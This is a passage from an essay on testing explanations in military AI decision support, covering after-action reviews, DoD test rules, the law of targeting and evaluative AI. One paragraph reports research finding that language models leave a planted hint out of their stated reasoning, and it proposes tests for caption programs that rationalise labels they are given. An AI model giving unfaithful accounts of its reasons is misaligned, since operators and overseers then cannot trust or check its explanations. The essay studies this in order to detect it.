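### Tools that already exist

The US Army has reviewed its own exercises in a structured way since the 1970s, in *after-action reviews*. Soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the procedure for a person who is judging an AI system:

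1. A facilitator sets out the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the AI's objectives.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, and only then sees the AI's explanation.
6. The assessor says whether to let the AI make such decisions, and what to change.
7. At the end, the assessor records what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

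Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the session. In the team's experiments, they repeated after every three decisions. In two studies with a StarCraft II agent, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the explanations to show that the agent's predictions were wrong. Both studies were qualitative, so they don't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

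In the launcher trial, such a review could reveal why a crew accepted a wrong flag. The crew gives its own account before reading the explanation, so testers can tell what the crew had believed. The review also teaches crews about the detector, so testers should either hold it after the last measured session or give the same review to every group with the detector, leaving out the explanation for crews that never had one.

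Roth and colleagues' 2022 report for the Army gives a fuller test plan, with a worked example. In the example, a hypothetical aid recommends landing zones to helicopter pilots picking up soldiers under fire. The pilots fly some scenarios that the aid handles well and others that it cannot handle, and testers count how often the pilots use its correct solutions and reject its wrong ones.

The example's current design couldn't isolate the effect of explanations, because it compares pilots who have the whole aid with pilots who have none and assesses the explanations through questionnaires. However, its series of studies is a good model, moving from a desktop simulator to a realistic cockpit and then to a team at linked workstations. The launcher trial could similarly collect its thousands of decisions at desks, then use a few full exercises to check whether the effect persists amid radio traffic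 and interruptions.

US rules for operational testing require some of the necessary evidence. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to include a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers.

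The manual doesn't require a comparison between advice with and without explanations, so a system could pass even if its explanations contributed nothing. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. This rules out language models like the one in Maven, whose fluent explanations most need testing, and many route-planning systems.

*From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, plans an experiment close to the one needed here. It will test whether explanations of object detection for defence support well-founded trust, or encourage over-reliance when the system's reliability changes.

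### What remains hard

The worst errors may be too rare to measure. If a system made a particular error once in 1,000 cases, crews would need about 200,000 cases to encounter it 200 times, even before allowing for repeated decisions by the same crew. Testers can plant the error, but only if they have thought of it. At the Army workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that efficient test design relies on knowing how similar systems have behaved. Radar has eighty years of tests and operators' experience, while AI has very little. A trial can therefore show that explanations help crews catch outdated launch sites without showing that explanations would help with an error nobody has seen yet.

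Testers still won't know what many vehicles in a war really were, but the military could find out more by sending a second drone to a random sample of flagged vehicles, whatever the crew had decided. The sample should be random because commanders would otherwise tend to investigate doubtful cases, which would make crews look less accurate than they are. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends fielding AI in phases to reduce risk, and the armed forces could also use these phases to test explanations. If a lottery decided which units received the explanations first, the others would serve as a comparison group until they received them too.

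Realistic images and launch-site lists are often classified, so outside researchers can't repeat the trial, and other military programmes may not learn the results. Frase recommended a shared store of test results, with versions redacted for different levels of classification. Outsiders could test the method on an unclassified copy of the detector, but the copy might make different errors from the real one.

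Updates are perhaps the most immediate problem. A trial with more than a hundred crews would take months, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models. An update can also make a faithful explanation false, for instance if the detector starts to rely on shadows while the screen still refers to launch sites. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommend testing continually from early in a system's life, rather than once.

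For explanations, this could mean separating the tests that need people from those that don't. After each update, a computer could rerun the withheld images, compare the new errors with the old ones, and check that the explanations still match what changes the output. Testers would call the crews back only if the results crossed limits set in advance. The Department of Defense manual already requires programmes to define what will trigger further testing after fielding. Choosing the limits is the hard part, because the detector's accuracy could change only slightly even when there is a large change in which vehicles it gets wrong.

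## Do operators need explanations, or is tested reliability enough?

Trials with a hundred crews are worth running only if operators have some use for explanations. Some writers doubt that they do, because soldiers already depend on equipment whose workings they couldn't describe, and manage by knowing when it is reliable. Others answer that a commander who doesn't know the basis of a recommendation may be unable to attack lawfully, however well the system did in tests.

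### Wood's handlers

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help engineers train a system and find out why it failed. But he argues that combatants mainly need to predict what the system will do, and that they learn this by training with it for a long time, as a handler does with an assault dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but knows when it will behave and when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs' motives better and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do.

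Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. A short one may omit the factor the system got wrong, and a long one takes time that combatants don't have. He cites a photograph of a dog where the heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looked much like the one supporting "transverse flute". Armed forces might also assume that anyone who can read the screen can run the system, and cut back on training. Explainability would then become a "check box" that gets a system approved.

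Part of the reply to Wood is in his own example. He can distinguish six ways his dog Buddy sniffs, and he writes that the reason for the sniffing affects what he has to do. If Buddy has found food, Wood must put him on the leash at once, because the food might be poisonous. Wood has learned to recognise causes through familiarity, and an operator who has learned that the detector flags anything near a known launch site has the same kind of knowledge. Wood would say that a stranger couldn't learn this from a written description. He may be right, but that is a reason to use explanations in training, where people have time to connect them with what the system does.

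Dog handlers also have advantages that operators often lack. A handler soon sees whether the dog was right, while an operator may never find out what a flagged vehicle was. A handler also keeps working with the same dog, whereas a supplier can replace a model within weeks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that frequent retraining can make a model obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. Such retraining would also make an operator's familiarity with the model obsolete.

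Much of Wood's 2024 argument concerns autonomous weapons, which may operate with nobody watching to read an explanation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military system don't always apply to another, and it discusses decision support separately. The same caution should apply to arguments in a system's favour. A missile that homes in on radar signals can do without explanations, but this doesn't show that they are unnecessary for an analyst who has a screen and a few minutes to read them.

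Wood uses the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner as an example of failed teamwork, and quotes an account that blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis system and a poor interface. If that account is right, an explanation would have been irrelevant. But Kahn and colleagues believe the crew overrode a correct identification, in which case seeing the system's reasons for it might have made them hesitate.

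Wood's more recent *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes it harder to treat reliability as sufficient. It adopts a finding by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A system could find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without ever taking account of the civilians beside them, and it would still get full marks on a test that counted only correct launcher flags.

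Wood and Rebera give the best example for those who favour reliability. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the operator watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. She never learns why the system made the mistake, but she doesn't need to, because the video shows that the person is unarmed. However, she could not tell from a video whether an entry in a list of launch sites is out of date.

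### Three rules of targeting

Sullivan's case for explanations rests on the law of war. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he argues that three of its rules assume a commander who knows what a recommendation is based on:

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell military targets from civilians, using reasonable judgement.
- *Proportionality*: they must weigh the harm they expect to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage they expect from the attack.
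- *Precautions in attack*: they must do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. This includes verifying that the target is military and choosing suitable weapons and methods.

Sullivan writes that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing the information behind the recommendation "and how it was weighed". These are separate requirements, because the information is evidence about the target, while the weighing is part of what caused the recommendation.

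Distinction mostly calls for evidence about the target. If a second drone films a crew loading a missile onto the parked vehicle, the commander has good grounds to treat it as a launcher, whatever led the detector to flag it, because she has used the flag only to decide where to look. But if the flag is her main evidence, she has to decide how much weight to give it. Test results give her the detector's average performance, but she can't learn from them that this flag rests on the same week-old report she has already taken into account.

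People are harder to classify than vehicles. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Sullivan quotes a US Navy handbook that calls for "an honest determination" based on all the relevant facts available. If software scores a man as a fighter because of his phone contacts, no photograph can confirm it, so the basis for the score may be nearly all the evidence. Wood notes that the law also requires attackers to presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which makes an unexplained score even weaker grounds for an attack.

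To judge proportionality, the commander needs to know who is near the launcher and what destroying it would achieve, not why the detector labelled it one. If software estimates that two civilians are in the yard, she should know what the estimate is based on, because a count of mobile phones at three in the morning is weak evidence of how many people will be there at noon. Sullivan worries most about software that itself weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. He cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If that is correct, explaining the machine's calculation wouldn't solve the problem, because a person would still have to make the judgement.

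The rule on precautions is the strongest argument for explaining what caused a system to flag something. A commander has time for only a few checks, and knowing the cause helps her choose them. Dorsey and Bo give this rule particular attention and are concerned that speed, cognitive bias and system errors can distort human oversight. An explanation won't help a commander who has no time to act on it.

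As Sullivan describes them, the rules always require evidence about the target and the civilians around it. They require the commander to know what caused an output only when the commander uses that output as evidence or needs the causes to check it. In those cases, a good average score doesn't meet the requirement.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether test results could replace an explanation. He fears that a system might give right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in war with disastrous results. But he also holds that commanders may assume the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the state's legal review. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and thinks they may need to set a threshold for each use. This would shift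 much of the burden from commanders to testers. However, a review can only approve the detector for a type of use, and the commander must still judge whether this vehicle is a launcher.

### Can soldiers explain themselves?

People who demand explanations from machines often assume that soldiers can supply them. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, disputes this. Kovite, a lawyer for the American Red Cross and an officer in the Army reserve, describes several experiments in which people misreported their own reasons:

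- Students memorised pairs of words and then named a laundry detergent. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" named Tide about twice as often as the others. Asked why, they said things like "My mom uses Tide", and none mentioned the words.
- People chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The experimenter then sometimes left them with the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made.
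- A patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected saw a chicken's foot with the left hemisphere, which handles most speech, and a snow shovel with the right. He pointed to both pictures. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Kovite adds that people are better at identifying what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and seems plausible to them. A soldier who fired because he saw a rifle can probably say so, but he is less likely to know that a week of attacks had made him more prone to mistake other objects for rifles. Kovite suspects something similar happened in Afghanistan in 2011, when US soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, having taken them for armed men building a fighting position.

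If soldiers can't reliably report the causes of their decisions, the causal-reasons standard for machines is stricter than the one armed forces apply to people. Kovite doesn't conclude that the standard should be dropped. She hopes explainable AI will be easier to correct than people are, because it could report its reasons accurately.

Her evidence also weakens Boothby's argument that human mistakes are less troubling than machine errors because people can identify and learn from them. If soldiers sincerely give the wrong reasons, an inquiry that relies on their testimony may draw the wrong lessons.

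But machines can also misreport the reasons for their choices. Testers who plant a hint in a language model's instructions are repeating the detergent experiment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that the model's final answers usually leave out the hint too. A program that writes captions for a separate detector resembles the patient with the shovel, since it has to explain a choice without access to what produced it. Testers could adapt the photograph experiment by giving the caption program the label "crane truck" when the detector's label was "launcher". If the program produced an equally fluent reason, its captions would be justifying the label they were given rather than reporting how the detector chose it.

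Kovite also expects machines to avoid circular reasoning. Before US forces mistakenly struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians and was told that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. A caption such as "flagged because it matches the launcher profile" is also circular, because it restates the classification without giving the evidence for it.

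There is still good reason to hold machines to the stricter standard, because testers can enforce it. They can rerun a detector a thousand times and change one input each time, but nobody can rerun a soldier's decision without the week of attacks that came before it. One model may also serve hundreds of operators, so a hidden cause can produce the same mistake in many places.

The reasons a soldier gives for a decision can be useful even if they didn't cause it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false. He said later that an attack with only five missiles made no sense and that ground radar showed nothing. Kovite thinks a "funny feeling" in his gut probably mattered more. But Petrov's superiors needed to know whether missiles were coming, and the missing radar signal was evidence that they weren't. An operator can use a machine's reasons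 in the same way if she can check them, but if those reasons didn't cause the machine's output, she can't use them to predict how it will behave next time.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose account of contrastive explanation shaped much of the field, now doubts that software should begin with a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are considering and then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than a hundred people preferred Bluster.

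Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The software may narrow the possibilities, but the user chooses which to examine. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

For the parked vehicle, the screen might list "launcher", "crane truck" and "decoy" as plausible and hide the rest. The operator selects "launcher" and sees what counts for and against it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate this with a *weight of evidence*:

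woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis and x is one piece of evidence. The weight is positive if x is more common when h is true. With logarithms to base 2, each +1 doubles the odds and each −1 halves them. The figures below are invented:

| Evidence | Share of launchers | Share of other vehicles | Weight for "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder on the roof | 80% | 20% | +2 |
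| Near a known launch site | 40% | 10% | +2 |
| Cold engine | 20% | 80% | −2 |
| No support trucks nearby | 40% | 80% | −1 |

The weights can be added, for a total of +1, if the pieces of evidence are independent among launchers and among other vehicles. If one in ten such vehicles is a launcher, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. Le and colleagues also allow for users to discount evidence they consider unimportant. An operator who saw only a recommendation could not do this. If she can see the weights and ignores the launch site because she knows it is abandoned, the total drops to −1 and the probability to about 5%.

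Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's recommendation with the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence on all three prices but no recommendation. When the model was wrong, 74% of answers in the first group matched it, compared with 53% in the second. When it was right, 18% of answers in the first group differed from it, compared with 24% in the second. The group without recommendations also had a better Brier score (0.27 against 0.29) and took no longer.

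This is a success, but the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If the same rates held for a more accurate model, the recommendation would cause fewer of these errors once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and every participant chose it.

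*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Its 375 participants estimated whether people earned more than the median income. Participants who could open the evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for those without AI and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Participants with the evidence took about ten seconds longer per case than those without AI. The evidence came from Shapley values and stayed hidden until participants clicked on it, so the result may reflect that format as much as Miller's idea.

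In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed. Knowing more about the task made people more accurate but didn't prevent this effect. Exploring evidence without a recommendation didn't significantly lower the amount needed, but it took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds for a plain recommendation, with no clear gain in accuracy.

Miller worries most that people will ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. In Kornowicz's experiment, 63% of those who had to click for the evidence did so in every round, which he regards as limited engagement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which 208 people checked factual claims, reports almost the same figure, with 64% opening both evidence documents for every claim, but calls the importance of evidence "striking". Its participants found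 the evidence useful more often than anything else on the screen, yet they still followed the AI in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), also about fact-checking, left out information on source credibility to limit bias. A targeting screen couldn't do that, since the age and origin of a report may decide the case.

Recommendations can also be useful. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), trained clinicians made better decisions in time-critical cases when AI gave them summarised information and recommendations than when they had no AI. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done with the information alone. But a recommendation that conflicted with their first judgement often made them question it, which suggests that recommendations can sometimes make people more careful.

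Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. This fits a planned strike on a building better than the hundreds of flags an analyst may handle in a day. Evaluative AI also does not remove recommendations altogether. When a drone photographs thousands of vehicles, software has to choose which ones the operator sees, and she may still need to know why it chose a particular vehicle.

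### When there is no record to consult

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the model. Pfaff, who directs research at the US Army War College, accepts that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answers and retrain the model. He calls such problems "puzzles", borrowing the term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. By contrast, he calls predicting what an enemy intends a "mystery", with no right answer to check against. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

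For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the *fit* of the whole team of people, software and procedures. He asks whether the team presents the situation clearly, produces plausible explanations of what is going on, and revises them as events unfold. He also cites a warning by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Improving the model alone could therefore make the team worse.

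Pfaff offers no way to measure fit, which weakens this view. He suggests that commanders assess it repeatedly during operations. But a staff that likes its software could easily persuade itself that the fit is good, so testers would still need outcomes they can count.

His distinction is still useful. Suppose the software recommends striking the parked vehicle tonight because its crew will move it before dawn. No past results cover this crew on this night, so the commander can only examine the assumptions, for example that the crew always moves after a drone passes over, and ask what would show them to be wrong. Explanations therefore matter most for plans and predictions, where there is no good record of reliability to use instead.

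### Which cases are the exceptions?

An operator can use both the detector's track record and an explanation to judge a single flag. Suppose that 80 of the detector's last 100 flags were right. Shape and heat caused 70 of the flags, and 66 of those were right (94%). Location alone caused the other 30, and only 14 of those were right (47%). An operator who knows only the overall figure might accept all 100, including the 20 wrong ones. If the screen also shows the cause of each flag, she can accept the 70 and look for a second source on the 30. She would then accept only 4 wrong flags, but she would take longer to confirm 14 real launchers.

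The cause alone wouldn't have been enough, since "near a known launch site" sounds like a good reason until she learns how often such flags are wrong. Here Wood's training and Sullivan's demand for a basis support each other, because training can teach her which causes to distrust and the screen shows her which cause is behind the flag.

A screen that shows only a reliability figure, such as 94% or 47%, would give the operator most of what she needs, and it may be the better design for decisions that take seconds. But it wouldn't let her use what she knows and the system doesn't. Suppose a patrol has just reported that the enemy abandoned the launch site last month. If the system based its flag on location, the report removes the flag's only support, but if it used shape and heat, the report changes little. She can't tell from a percentage which evidence the system used.

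She can use the patrol's report correctly only if the explanation is faithful. If the screen lists shape and heat when the location caused the flag, she will dismiss the report as irrelevant, and she would have been safer with the percentage instead.
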